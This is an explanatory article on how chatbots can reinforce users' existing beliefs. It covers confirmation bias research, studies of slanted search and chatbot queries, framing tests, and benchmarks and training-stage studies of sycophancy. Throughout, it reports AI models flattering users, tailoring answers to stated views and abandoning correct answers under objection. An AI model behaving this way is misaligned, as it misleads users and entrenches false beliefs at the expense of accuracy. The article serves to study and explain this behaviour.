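# How relying on chatbots for research can reinforce what a person already believes

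## What the feedback loop is and how to recognise one

People who research a question with a chatbot, a program that writes its replies using a large language model, usually start with some idea of the answer. That idea can shape how they word the question, and the wording can shape the reply. A feedback loop forms when the reply makes them surer of the idea and their next question therefore takes more for granted. The human part of this loop is much older than chatbots, and psychologists were running experiments on it by 1960. The newer part is a source that writes fresh text for each question and can favour the asker's view.

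In an invented example, Ruth gets a headache a few times a month and suspects aged cheese, because the last bad one came on the evening after a cheese board. She asks a chatbot, "Why does aged cheese give me headaches?" rather than asking what tends to cause headaches like hers. In the reply she reads about a compound in aged cheese, how it might act on blood vessels, and two studies. This fits the evening she remembers, so she counts it in favour of her idea. She is busy and doesn't open the studies. She decides to give up cheese and posts her conclusion on a headache forum. A week later she asks the chatbot, "Which other foods contain the compound that causes my headaches?", now treating her suspicion as fact.

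In the loop, Ruth asks a question, receives an answer, weighs it, checks it, decides on it and publishes it. At most of these steps, bias can come from Ruth, the model or both. Ruth may well be right about the cheese, but her confidence would have grown in much the same way if she were wrong.

### Confirmation bias in searching and in reading

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or credit evidence that fits a belief one already holds. It includes two habits that can occur separately. Some people look only where they are likely to find support, which is biased search. Others look everywhere but judge unwelcome findings more harshly than welcome ones, which is biased reading. Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found both in experiments on affirmative action and gun control. Participants who could choose whose arguments they read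 chose the side they already agreed with. When they read arguments from both sides, they argued against the contrary ones and accepted the supporting ones without challenge.

The classic demonstration of biased search is a number puzzle. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students proposed other sets of three numbers and heard whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it at their first announcement. Twenty-two announced a wrong rule, nearly always too narrow, such as "increasing in twos", and one never announced a rule.

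One first-year student tried 1 3 5, then 16 18 20, then 99 101 103, heard "yes" each time, and announced that the rule was adding two, since the numbers could "hardly have any other connection". She was still stuck after 45 minutes. The 22 students whose first rule was wrong had proposed fewer than four sets on average before announcing it, compared with eight for those who got it right, and an average of 4% of their sets drew a "no", compared with 21%. Of the 22, 18 announced a rule that repeated the reason they had given for their first set. Even after learning that a rule was wrong, students proposed another set that fitted it more than half the time.

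All the answers in Wason's puzzle were true, and the experimenter had no interest in pleasing anyone. So an accurate source does not by itself protect a person who only asks questions that should get a "yes" if their belief is right.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought that "confirmation bias" was a misleading name for what Wason's students did. They called it a positive test strategy, which means testing a hypothesis by looking for cases that should occur if it is true. The strategy fails in Wason's puzzle because every set that increases in twos also fits the true rule, "increasing numbers", so a positive test can never get a "no". When the guess is broader than the rule, only a positive test can expose the mistake. For example, if the rule were "consecutive even numbers" and the guess were "increasing in twos", 1 3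 5 would fit the guess but break the rule. Outside the laboratory, people seldom know which of these situations they are in.

They may, however, know roughly how common the thing they want to explain is, and Klayman and Ha showed that this is often enough. Suppose Ruth keeps a diary for 100 days, with cheese on 10 of them, a headache on 10, and both on 4. Six of the 10 cheese days count against her idea because no headache followed, and so do 6 of the 90 other days, because she had a headache anyway. A cheese day is therefore nine times as likely as any other day to be a counterexample (6 in 10 against 1 in 15). In general, if the hypothesis and the phenomenon each cover a share p of all cases, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to find a counterexample as a test of a case outside the hypothesis. This makes positive tests the better choice whenever p is below one half. Most things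 people want to explain are fairly rare, and most hypotheses people take seriously cover about as many cases as the thing they are meant to explain, so Klayman and Ha regarded the strategy as a good default that goes badly wrong in particular settings.

Ruth's question to the chatbot looks like a sensible positive test, but the defence of positive testing only applies to tests that can fail. Her diary test can fail, because she may eat cheese and have to write "no headache". A cooperative reply to "Why does aged cheese give me headaches?" gives reasons why it would, and people who ate the cheese and felt fine don't naturally come up.

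The standard reference on biased reading is *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers chose 48 students, half of them supporters of capital punishment and half opponents, and gave each student two made-up studies, one in which the death penalty appeared to deter murder and one in which it did not. The students first read a card with the result, then a description of the method with criticisms of it, and rated each study on scales from −8 to 8. Supporters rated the pro-deterrence study as better conducted by 3.1 points, while opponents favoured the other study by 1.8. The students also reported how their attitudes had changed. Supporters put themselves 1.5 points further in favour and opponents 1.7 points further against, so the two groups seemed to move apart after reading the same evidence.

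The gap in the ratings has held up well, but the finding that the two sides moved further apart has not. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found much the same gap (3.2 points among supporters, 2.8 among opponents). Participants also reported becoming more extreme, as they had in the original study. But Guess and Coppock object that everyone in the 1979 study read the same mixture of evidence, so there was no control group. When they randomly varied how much evidence for and against people read, both supporters and opponents shifted towards the evidence they were given. They add that no replication has found polarisation when it compared attitudes before and after, instead of asking people how much they had changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, made the weaker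 claim that polarisation is real but infrequent. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even when polarisation occurs, it is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

The modest finding is enough to explain the chatbot case. Ruth can grow surer about cheese if she gives supporting studies a little more credit than they deserve and contrary ones seldom turn up in the exchange, even if reading evidence against her view would not make her surer.

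### Sycophancy, hallucination and automation bias

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to the user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy. Batista and Griffiths (2026) give an example in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. If someone asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer "or is it just me?", then asks whether they are getting shorter, it is likely to agree both times. Ruth would see the same pattern if the chatbot gave her reasons to blame cheese when she blamed it, but reasons to rule it out when she wrote that cheese surely could not be the problem.

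Hallucination is false content that a model presents as fact, whether or not it suits the user. If one of Ruth's two studies does not exist, it is a hallucination, and it could as easily have found that the cheese was not to blame. Batista and Griffiths distinguish hallucination, which introduces falsehoods, from sycophancy, which biases the answer towards what the user already believes. A sycophantic answer can mislead by what it leaves out even when every sentence is true, and checking each sentence for errors will not catch this. The two can also coincide, as when the invented study happens to support Ruth.

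Automation bias is a fault in the person: accepting a machine's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Ruth's neighbour has no theory at all about his headaches. He types in his symptoms, reads "probably dehydration" and looks no further. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes something close to this under the name of uncalibrated reliance, in which the output anchors the doctor's judgment and the doctor settles any disagreement by deferring to the system. (Sánchez offers this as a conceptual sketch, one end of a continuum, and does not claim to have observed doctors who fit it.)

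Automation bias doesn't depend on a prior belief, and it can even weaken the feedback loop. A user who defers to every answer will also accept one that contradicts them, whereas a user with a strong confirmation bias will argue with it. Deference becomes a problem when the model is sycophantic, because the user then relies on a source that already favours their view to weigh the evidence.

### The two-arrow test

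In a feedback loop, a user's beliefs affect the chatbot's output, and that output affects the user's beliefs. None of these biases is a loop by itself. To test the first effect, researchers can vary the belief that a user holds or states, keep everything else the same, and see whether the question or the reply changes. To test the second, they can randomly assign users different outputs and compare their beliefs afterwards. A study that tests only one of these effects can show only part of a loop.

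In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) tested in separate studies whether people's beliefs shape their web searches and whether the results shape their beliefs. In one study, 713 people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, rated what they believed, and wrote a search term. The more favourable their belief, the more their term leaned towards health benefits (a correlation of 0.34). In another, 674 people also wrote a search term, but the search engine ignored it without telling them and returned results for either the "health benefits" or the "health risks" of their chosen item, at random. Those who got the benefits page ended up with a more favourable view than those who got the risks page (4.30 against 3.62 on the rating scale).

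That design is clean because the researchers cut the link between what people believed and what they saw, but this also meant that nobody completed the loop. Each person searched only once, so nobody wrote a second query with the altered belief. The two studies make a loop in web search plausible, but they do not measure one. Batista and Griffiths come closer with a three-round chatbot version of Wason's puzzle, where people's beliefs can affect what they see and what they see can affect their beliefs.

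Growing confidence over a long exchange is weaker evidence of a feedback loop than it seems. Ten articles against cheese, all written before Ruth was born, could also make her steadily more confident, but there would be no loop because her beliefs could not have affected the text. A better test would show the chatbot's replies to Ruth to a second person who started with the same suspicion but had no influence on the replies. If that person became as confident as Ruth did, the chatbot's responsiveness to her added nothing to her confidence.

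### How the turns add up

Loop gain, written g, is how much further a one-point change in belief moves that belief after one full turn of the loop. It is the product of the strengths of the two arrows, one from belief to the reply's slant and the other from slant back to belief. If each extra point of belief makes the reply 0.2 units more slanted, and each unit of slant moves belief by 2.5 points, then g is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. If either arrow is missing, g is zero.

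The numbers in the following illustration are invented too. A bad evening moves Ruth's belief about cheese up by 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. With g = 0.5 the next turn adds 2 points, the one after that adds 1, then a half, and so on. The total closes in on 8. For any initial shift x and any constant g between 0 and 1, the sum is

x + gx + g²x + … = x/(1 − g).

So a real loop can still settle, in this case after doubling the original push. At g = 0.9 the same 4 points would end up as 40. At g = 1 every turn adds another 4, so the shift never settles, and above 1 each turn adds more than the last. No belief can go past 100, so in practice the gain has to fall as the person approaches certainty. A negative g describes a source that pushes back, as one hopes a good colleague will. With g = −0.5 the 4 points shrink to about 2.7.

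These cases are hard to distinguish in a short experiment. After three turns the total is 13.8 points with g = 0.9 and 16 points with g = 1, and the noise in people's ratings could easily hide that difference, even though only the first loop eventually settles. There is also no reason to expect g to stay constant. It may be high while a topic is new to Ruth and drop once she has heard every argument, or it may rise as her questions become more committed.

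### One answer, one conversation, many users

People use the word "loop" for processes of very different sizes. In the smallest, Ruth asks one question, reads the answer and changes her mind a little. At this scale, researchers can measure both how her belief shapes the question and how the answer changes her belief. But nothing has compounded yet, because she hasn't asked another question shaped by her changed belief.

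In one long conversation, Ruth's belief goes back to the chatbot through her new questions, which reflect it, and through her earlier messages, which the chatbot normally takes as input along with each new one. Batista and Griffiths mention conversations that run for hours or even days, after which users often report feeling that they have made a big discovery. Conversations this long have enough turns for the size of g to matter a great deal.

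At the largest scale, the loop runs through other people, involving many users and models over months or years. Ruth's forum post may persuade a stranger who never spoke to her chatbot, or end up in the text on which a company trains its next model. To show a loop of this size, researchers would have to trace text from one conversation into later outputs, and then into what later users believe. They can learn little about it from a gain measured in single conversations, because one person's belief can escalate without leaving any trace in public text, and a lean too small to matter to any one user could still skew the shared body of text if it recurs across millions of conversations.

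## Asking the question: how a belief enters the prompt

A person can pass a belief to a chatbot without stating an opinion, as Ruth did when she asked why aged cheese gave her headaches. Leung and Urminsky provide the fullest evidence on how often people word questions this way and how the wording affects their beliefs. Their series of 21 studies, mostly on web search but partly on chatbots, had 9,906 participants in all and includes the two food studies described earlier.

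### How far beliefs show in search terms

At the start of the series, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and wrote search terms they would use to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis then rated which way each term leaned. Most leaned neither way, and the share that leaned ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of the coronavirus. But the terms tended to lean towards what their writers already believed, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24.

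These correlations are small. A correlation of 0.24 means that people's beliefs account for about 6% of the variation in how their search terms lean, and 0.13 means less than 2%. Even the 0.34 for foods that people picked themselves means about 12%. Urminsky, interviewed in Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), said that a balanced term may well be the most common choice on some topics, but that people who don't choose one tend to slant their term towards their own view.

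Few people say they do this on purpose. In the food study, only 8% said they had searched to confirm what they believed, and the correlation was still 0.31 without them. Biz New Orleans' *Tulane study reveals online searches reinforce bias* wrongly reported that 90% of people unknowingly phrase their searches to reinforce their beliefs. Roughly 90% did not report wanting confirmation, but many of them used neutral search terms.

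Searches also lean one way outside the laboratory. Of the 73 most common Google searches about caffeine, 26% did so. In the weeks after the 2020 US presidential election, the higher a state's Republican vote, the more its residents searched for "Trump win" or "Trump won" rather than the Biden equivalents (a correlation of 0.53). This correlation can't be compared with the 0.13 to 0.24 because it is based on state averages, which smooth out the differences between individuals.

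### What a slanted question brings back

People who search for "caffeine health benefits" probably already think better of caffeine than people who search for its risks, so a difference in their beliefs afterwards would prove little about the effect of the search. As in their food study, Leung and Urminsky avoided this problem by randomly assigning which side people saw. Across six studies, 1,658 people each received one of two opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", searched for it on Google and then rated their beliefs.

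A gap in beliefs between the two groups could come from the wording of the search term rather than from the results. To rule that out, the researchers showed 251 people the same page of balanced caffeine results, but told each person it came from a search for benefits, for risks or for both. Beliefs did not differ among these three groups, so the gap came from the results.

The table gives the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average beliefs, measured in standard deviations. A d of 0.5 is usually called medium and 0.8 large.

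| Topic | Belief and slant of search term (r) | Gap after Google results (d) | Gap after ChatGPT 3.5 answers (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | 0.13 | 1.08 | printed as 0.1, probably an error |
| Gas prices | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crime rates | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 0.24 | 0.50 | not tested |
| Bitcoin | 0.21 | 0.69 | not tested |
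| A food the person chose | 0.34 | about 0.35 | not tested |

Two of the printed figures cannot be right. For the chosen food, the paper reports a d of 1.97, but the test statistic beside it implies about 0.35. For caffeine on ChatGPT, it reports a d of 0.1 as significant at the 0.001 level. The 774 people in that study were split into eight groups, so each comparison involved fewer than 200 of them, and d would have to be nearly 0.5 to reach that level. A digit is probably missing, since the other three ChatGPT effects are all close to 0.5.

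Participants in the ChatGPT study read an answer that ChatGPT 3.5 had written to one of the slanted terms, rather than typing a prompt themselves. Although the answers mentioned the other side, readers still came away with different beliefs. In the Chicago Booth Review interview, Urminsky said such an answer usually has perhaps three detailed paragraphs on what the user asked about, then a caveat at the end. He thinks readers respond to the relative weight of what they are shown, which a closing caveat hardly changes. The results don't suggest that chatbots are generally worse than search engines. The gap in beliefs about crime rates was larger with ChatGPT than with search, but the gap for nuclear energy was much smaller.

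What people search for can also affect their behaviour. In the Netherlands, 346 undergraduates searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then picked an energy drink to take home. In the benefits group, 52% chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% in the risks group.

These findings all concern slanted search terms that the researchers supplied. People's own terms are usually much milder. In an experiment that tested those, 751 people rated their beliefs about caffeine, wrote a search term and then searched. Half used their own term, and the other half had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among people who used their own terms, each extra point of belief before the search was associated with 0.64 extra points afterwards, compared with 0.55 among those who used the balanced term. The difference is statistically significant, but most of the association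 between earlier and later beliefs remained after a balanced search, as one would expect when people already know something about coffee.

The same experiment allows a rough estimate of loop gain. Leung and Urminsky calculated that 0.045 of the 0.64 came through the slant of the search term. Their other estimates of what the balanced search removed are 0.09 and 0.14. If the gain for a turn of web search lies between 0.045 and 0.14, an initial push of 4 points would settle at between 4.2 and 4.7, a small increase. The estimate comes from comparing different people after one search on a fairly bland topic, though, and a search engine doesn't take in a user's earlier messages as a chatbot does.

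Other experiments have found no reinforcement. In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, online search made people less likely to believe a piece of misinformation, whatever goal the researchers had set for the search. The drop was largest among people who were inclined to believe the claim and had been told to look for support for it. The same searches also left participants with colder feelings towards South Korea and Koreans living in Japan. One possible explanation for the drop in belief is that a search for support also turns up corrections when a claim is false and well known. A slanted query can reinforce a belief only if the results are slanted too, and they aren't always. In *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior*, participants' beliefs barely changed over the task, whether or not they started with a bias.

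### Second searches, reminders and broader answers

People could search again if they noticed that their results were one-sided. But when Leung and Urminsky had half of a group of 130 people do a second caffeine search, it did not visibly weaken the link between their beliefs before and after. The correlation was 0.73 for them and 0.58 for people who searched once. With about 65 people in each half, a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

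Another 431 people searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Some of them first had to consider how their beliefs might differ if they had used the opposite term. The gap between the benefits and risks groups was 1.67 points on a seven-point scale without this one-question reminder and 0.87 with it. The reminder therefore removed about half the effect, which is more than the paper's summary of "limited efficacy" suggests. The rest probably remained because people still saw only a one-sided page and had to guess what the other page would have contained.

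The researchers then built a search engine that could ignore what people typed and show them other results. In a study with 333 people, those who saw results on caffeine's benefits ended up most positive about it, those who saw a balanced set were in the middle, and those who saw its risks or the results for their own search term were most negative. So the pages that exist on a topic can skew what people find, whatever they believed beforehand. In a smaller study, 193 people saw either the results for their own term or a list that alternated those with balanced results. Those who saw the mixed list had more positive views of caffeine (4.72 versus 4.22).

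In the chatbot version, 793 people were asked to find out how age affects mental abilities. Each typed a question, and a custom interface passed it to ChatGPT with a hidden instruction to give either the most relevant and accurate answer or a balanced answer with pros, cons and several perspectives. Both instructions limited the reply to about 250 words. People who read the balanced answers took a more positive view of how age affects mental abilities (3.98 against 3.40), and rated their answers just as useful and relevant as the other group did. A search-engine study of the same topic, with 770 people, produced a similar difference.

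Leung and Urminsky describe these results as belief updating, but they report only a shift in the average belief. Nobody scored the beliefs for accuracy, so it is hard to know whether the broad answers left people better informed or just more optimistic about old age. In the Chicago Booth Review interview, Urminsky adds that broader results help if the added material is as good as what was already there. Adding conspiracy sites to the results would not help someone who looks up where Barack Obama was born.

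Some products have rewritten the user's question. When the researchers gave an early AI version of Microsoft's Bing the query "nuclear energy is good", it searched for "nuclear energy pros and cons". Urminsky says the effect of the slanted wording disappeared on topics where Bing did this. But Bing did not rewrite queries consistently, and a study of caffeine searches on Bing with 296 people still found the usual effect.

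### How people ask when the source can talk back

People tend to type a few keywords into a search engine but full sentences into a chatbot, which leaves more room for an opinion. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested whether this makes people's questions more one-sided. They assigned each of 115 Americans one of three controversial topics (universal health care, federal money for sanctuary cities, or student debt relief) and asked them to make at least three queries and then write a short essay. Forty people used a conventional search engine, 38 used a chatbot built on GPT-4, and 37 used the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same balanced collection of documents.

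Two coders sorted every query by whether it fitted the person's prior attitude, went against it or did neither. Confirmatory querying was measured as the percentage of a person's queries that fitted their attitude minus the percentage that went against it. This difference averaged 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, 15.0 with the plain chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot that gave links. People asked the chatbots about three and a half questions each, so the chatbot averages amount to roughly one extra question in favour of their own side for every two people.

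The chatbot questions were wordier and more expressive. One participant called American college prices "disgusting" before asking whether those prices weren't the real issue. But search-engine users could also be selective when choosing which links to open, and on average they opened 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't. Some of the bias that chatbot users put into their questions may instead appear in search-engine users' choice of links.

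Participants' attitudes to the topic did not change in any group, and their essays were about equally one-sided whichever system they had used. The one sign of a difference came when they then read two new articles, one from each side. Chatbot users more strongly preferred the article that matched their views. Their agreement with the two articles differed by about 1.8 points, compared with 0.8 among search-engine users.

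In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues instructed the chatbot to lean towards the user's view for 73 new participants and had it retrieve only supportive or neutral documents. For another 75, the chatbot leaned against the user's view. The comparison group was the 75 chatbot users from the first experiment, which is a weakness because participants were not randomly assigned between that group and the new ones.

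Confirmatory querying was 42.9 points with the agreeing chatbot, 15.6 with the neutral one and 12.3 with the opposing one. The difference between the neutral and opposing chatbots could easily be chance, but the opposing chatbot did affect what people wrote. The balance of essay sentences in favour of the writer's prior view was 52 points after the agreeing chatbot, 35 after the neutral one and 16 after the opposing one. Participants could tell when the chatbot was biased against them, but those who used the agreeing version did not rate it as significantly more biased in their favour than the neutral group rated theirs.

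The web-search studies leave out how a source's replies shape the user's next questions. Replies can do this without changing what the user believes. With the agreeing chatbot, questions became far more one-sided, but attitudes shifted by only 0.27 points on a six-point scale, not quite a significant difference from the neutral chatbot. People may just follow up on what is on the screen. One participant wrote "Yeah, give me that information please" and asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities, which reads like someone accepting an offer. A transcript full of leading questions is therefore poor evidence of how sure the user is, because it can suggest more commitment than they have.

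Source links made no noticeable difference in either experiment. People clicked on an average of 0.43 links per session, so they mostly missed any balance the linked articles might have offered.

Both experiments lasted only about 20 minutes, including the surveys, and used a model from June 2023. Sharma and colleagues deliberately built the bias into their chatbot, through both its documents and its instructions, and they acknowledge that an unintended bias might be weaker. The result for the neutral chatbot may hold up better as models change, because it depends mostly on how people write to a chatbot.

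### How models respond to a reworded question

A chatbot's answer will probably follow the wording of the question, because a language model produces text that is likely to come next given the text already there. Du (2025) points out in *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* that "Why is the theory X definitely true?" invites a reply that starts from X being true. The article offers an argument but no data. The mechanism it describes is also different from a model's tendency to agree with views that users openly state, which has separate causes in how companies train models.

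*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested models that answer health questions from documents they are given. Each question was worded in three ways, one presupposing the correct answer, one neutral and one presupposing the wrong answer. Across all the models and datasets, answers were most often correct when the question presupposed the correct answer and least often correct when it presupposed the wrong one. Models often went along with the wrong presupposition even when they had helpful documents. Connecting a chatbot to good sources therefore does not fully prevent a leading question from distorting its answer.

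*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, built from 756 cases in law, medicine, finance and robotics. In one case, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed, and the model must classify the legal problem. The right label is "courts" and a tempting wrong one is "consumer". In the paper's worked example, the model answers yes to both "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" Other versions add a true but selective premise, such as the customer's dissatisfaction with the shop, before asking whether it is a consumer question. The facts of the case stay the same in every version.

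The nine models they tested often had good average accuracy but hardly ever got every version of a case right. Each yes-or-no case has at least 54 versions, so even a model that got 95% of them right, with its errors scattered at random, would have a perfect record on only about 6% of cases. A near-zero score therefore shows that answers are inconsistent, but showing that they lean the way the question does requires a comparison with neutral wording, like the one in the health tests. *DeFrame* (2026) found similar inconsistency beyond factual questions, with positive and negative wordings changing how much social bias a model appears to have.

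*FramingQA* tested nine open models, each with at most 70 billion parameters, so its results don't settle how the big commercial chatbots of late 2026 behave. A multiple-choice label is also unlike the long reply that Ruth gets. In both kinds of study, changing the wording while keeping the facts fixed changed what came back. Neither kind has yet followed a current chatbot's users from a belief to a question, to an answer, and on to the next question.

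### One question in three wordings

When Ruth asks a model "Why does aged cheese give me headaches?", she is asking for mechanisms and for studies that found a link. The model can answer her question without mentioning the trials that found no link.

She could have asked the opposite: "Why is aged cheese probably not the cause of my headaches?" This wording prompts the chatbot to look for trials that found no link, flaws in the trials that did, and other possible causes from the evening of the cheese board, such as the wine or the late night. It is as slanted as her own version, and if the cheese is to blame, the answer could lead her to give up a correct idea.

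A neutral wording would be "What could cause headaches like mine, and what is the evidence for and against each cause?" To answer this, the model has to retrieve a list of candidates, which should include cheese only if there is evidence for it. Kim and colleagues don't count any yes-or-no question as neutral, because it has to name one of the possible answers. If Ruth asks "Does aged cheese cause headaches?", she might get a fair summary of the research on cheese and never hear about the wine.

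## What the model returns when the user has stated a view

So far Ruth has only implied her view. People often state theirs, as in "I'm fairly sure aged cheese gives me headaches. What does the research say?" A chatbot can then side with the user by inventing support for the view, selecting true facts that favour it, or praising it without adding evidence.

### Invented support, selected support and praise

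An answer might describe an invented trial in which people's headaches eased after they gave up cheese. This is a hallucination that happens to support Ruth's view, and she can catch it by looking up the trial.

Selection is harder to catch because every sentence can be true. Suppose that five real trials exist, that two found a link with cheese and three did not, and that the answer describes only the two. (Researchers who model belief mathematically call a chatbot that does only this a factual sycophant.)

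The model might praise Ruth by writing, "You clearly pay close attention to your body, and most people never spot a pattern like this." The compliment says nothing about cheese, but it can still make her more confident if she takes it as a sign that she is right. Cheng and colleagues have published experiments in *Science* on how people respond to affirming answers.

Most tests of sycophancy count cases where a model picks a wrong answer or drops a right one, and a few score praise. A model's choice of what to include is difficult to score because the evaluator has to know what the answer left out. Only one of the tests described below, on political explanations, comes close to measuring this, so the published rates are weak evidence about the kind of bias a careful researcher is most likely to miss.

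### How often models give way

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on maths problems and medical questions. After a model answered, the researchers objected and compared its new answer with the old one. The objections came in four strengths: plain disagreement, a claim of expertise, a made-up justification and a fake citation. In another version, the objection came before the model had answered.

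Of 15,345 responses, 58.2% were classified as sycophantic. That total consists of the 43.5% in which the model changed a wrong answer to a right one and the 14.7% in which it changed a right answer to a wrong one. Only the second group fits the definition of sycophancy as agreement at the expense of accuracy. Most of the changes in that group were on medical questions.

Even so, the 14.7% figure understates the risk that a correct answer will turn wrong, because the 15,345 responses include many that were wrong from the start. If half of the first answers had been right, for example, about 29% of those right answers would have turned wrong.

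Fanous and colleagues also reported that models gave way more often when the objection came before the answer (61.8% against 56.5% on the maths problems). Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed a flaw in this comparison. At the two mildest strengths of objection, the early version named an answer, while the later one only expressed doubt. They added a named answer to the later objection and tested three small open models. Across five comparisons, this raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14 to 49 percentage points. When both objections named an answer, models gave way less to the early one in three of the five comparisons, the opposite of the original result. What the user names therefore seems to matter at least as much as when they object, and Ruth names a suspected cause whenever she mentions cheese.

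In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models of about seven billion parameters multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. They put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before each question, always naming a wrong answer. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Some of that agreement is coincidence, since a model guessing at random among four options would match the user a quarter of the time. Some of the seven models are also weak enough that they probably knew few of the correct answers to begin with.

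The models agreed no more often with users who described themselves as experts than with those who called themselves beginners. They agreed more often when users stated a wrong answer as their own belief than when the prompt attributed it to someone else, by an average of 13.6 percentage points across all seven models and all levels of expertise. Llama 3.1, for example, agreed 49% of the time when a beginner stated the wrong answer as their own, compared with 24% when the prompt attributed it to another beginner.

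*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which chat models dropped a correct answer on 10% to 80% of questions after an objection, depending on the model and the wording. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures shouldn't be read as rates for current ones.

Companies have tried to reduce sycophancy since then. OpenAI reported that it had done so in GPT-5, released in August 2025, but the model still did badly on ELEPHANT, a test of how far models affirm people who ask for personal advice. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared newer models using scenarios about conflicts at work and in private life. Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently had the lowest sycophancy scores, while Grok 4.20 Reasoning, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored moderate to high.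 Many models also appeared more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about work conflicts. However, language models did the scoring, and their ratings could be consistent without matching what people would call sycophantic. The scores also don't measure how likely a model is to answer a factual question wrongly.

### Preference training and the case against it as the main cause

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training. People choose which of two answers they prefer, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to pick answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the chatbot learns to agree.

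*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by researchers at Anthropic, found that both human raters and the models trained on their choices frequently preferred sycophantic answers to truthful corrections, according to the summary in *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice from chatbots. This shows that preference training can reward sycophancy, but not how sycophantic the models would have been without it.

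OpenAI gave a similar explanation when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, after widespread complaints that the chatbot mirrored users' feelings uncritically. According to *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (Germani and Spitale, 2026), the company said that raters had rewarded cheerful, supportive answers that avoided confrontation, and that the reward model had learned to score such answers higher. OpenAI knows how it trained the model, so its account deserves some weight. But OpenAI made this diagnosis after the event, and it explains why the update was worse than the previous version but not where the tendency began.

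To find out where in training sycophancy begins, researchers need versions of the same model saved at different points. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested such versions of three small open models in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on example requests paired with good answers, and preference training usually comes after that. The researchers used three tests: objections to correct answers, questions on which the user has already given an opinion, and requests for personal advice. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy, and 50% is neutral on the opinion test.

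| Test | Model | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After preference training | As released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objections | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Objections | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Objections | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
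| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. The jump on advice came before preference training, and OLMo 3's biggest rise on opinions came after it, when its developers trained the model on tasks with checkable answers. Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly the training data triggered a pattern of activity inside the models that goes with sycophancy. Answers that raters preferred triggered it more than answers they rejected, which fits the Anthropic finding. But the instruction-tuning examples triggered it about as strongly on average as the preference data, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them.

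This is good evidence against preference training as the main cause in these three models. It is weaker evidence about the major commercial chatbots, which are much larger and whose training outsiders can't examine step by step. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that frontier models wrote many of the instruction-tuning examples. Those models had been through preference training themselves, so some of the raters' bias could have been passed on through those examples.

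### What models learn from text alone

The mechanism Du described for leading questions could also work on stated beliefs, because text that agrees with a belief is often a likely continuation of it. This mechanism requires only pretraining. Some deference is also sensible, since in ordinary text a professor who says the answer is B is usually worth listening to.

Yao and colleagues tested the idea on 13 versions of open models from five families, including some that had only been pretrained. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without an added claim and measured the probability the model gave each option. This let them separate how much a claim shifted a model's answer from how strongly the model favored that answer. Most studies of sycophancy combine the two.

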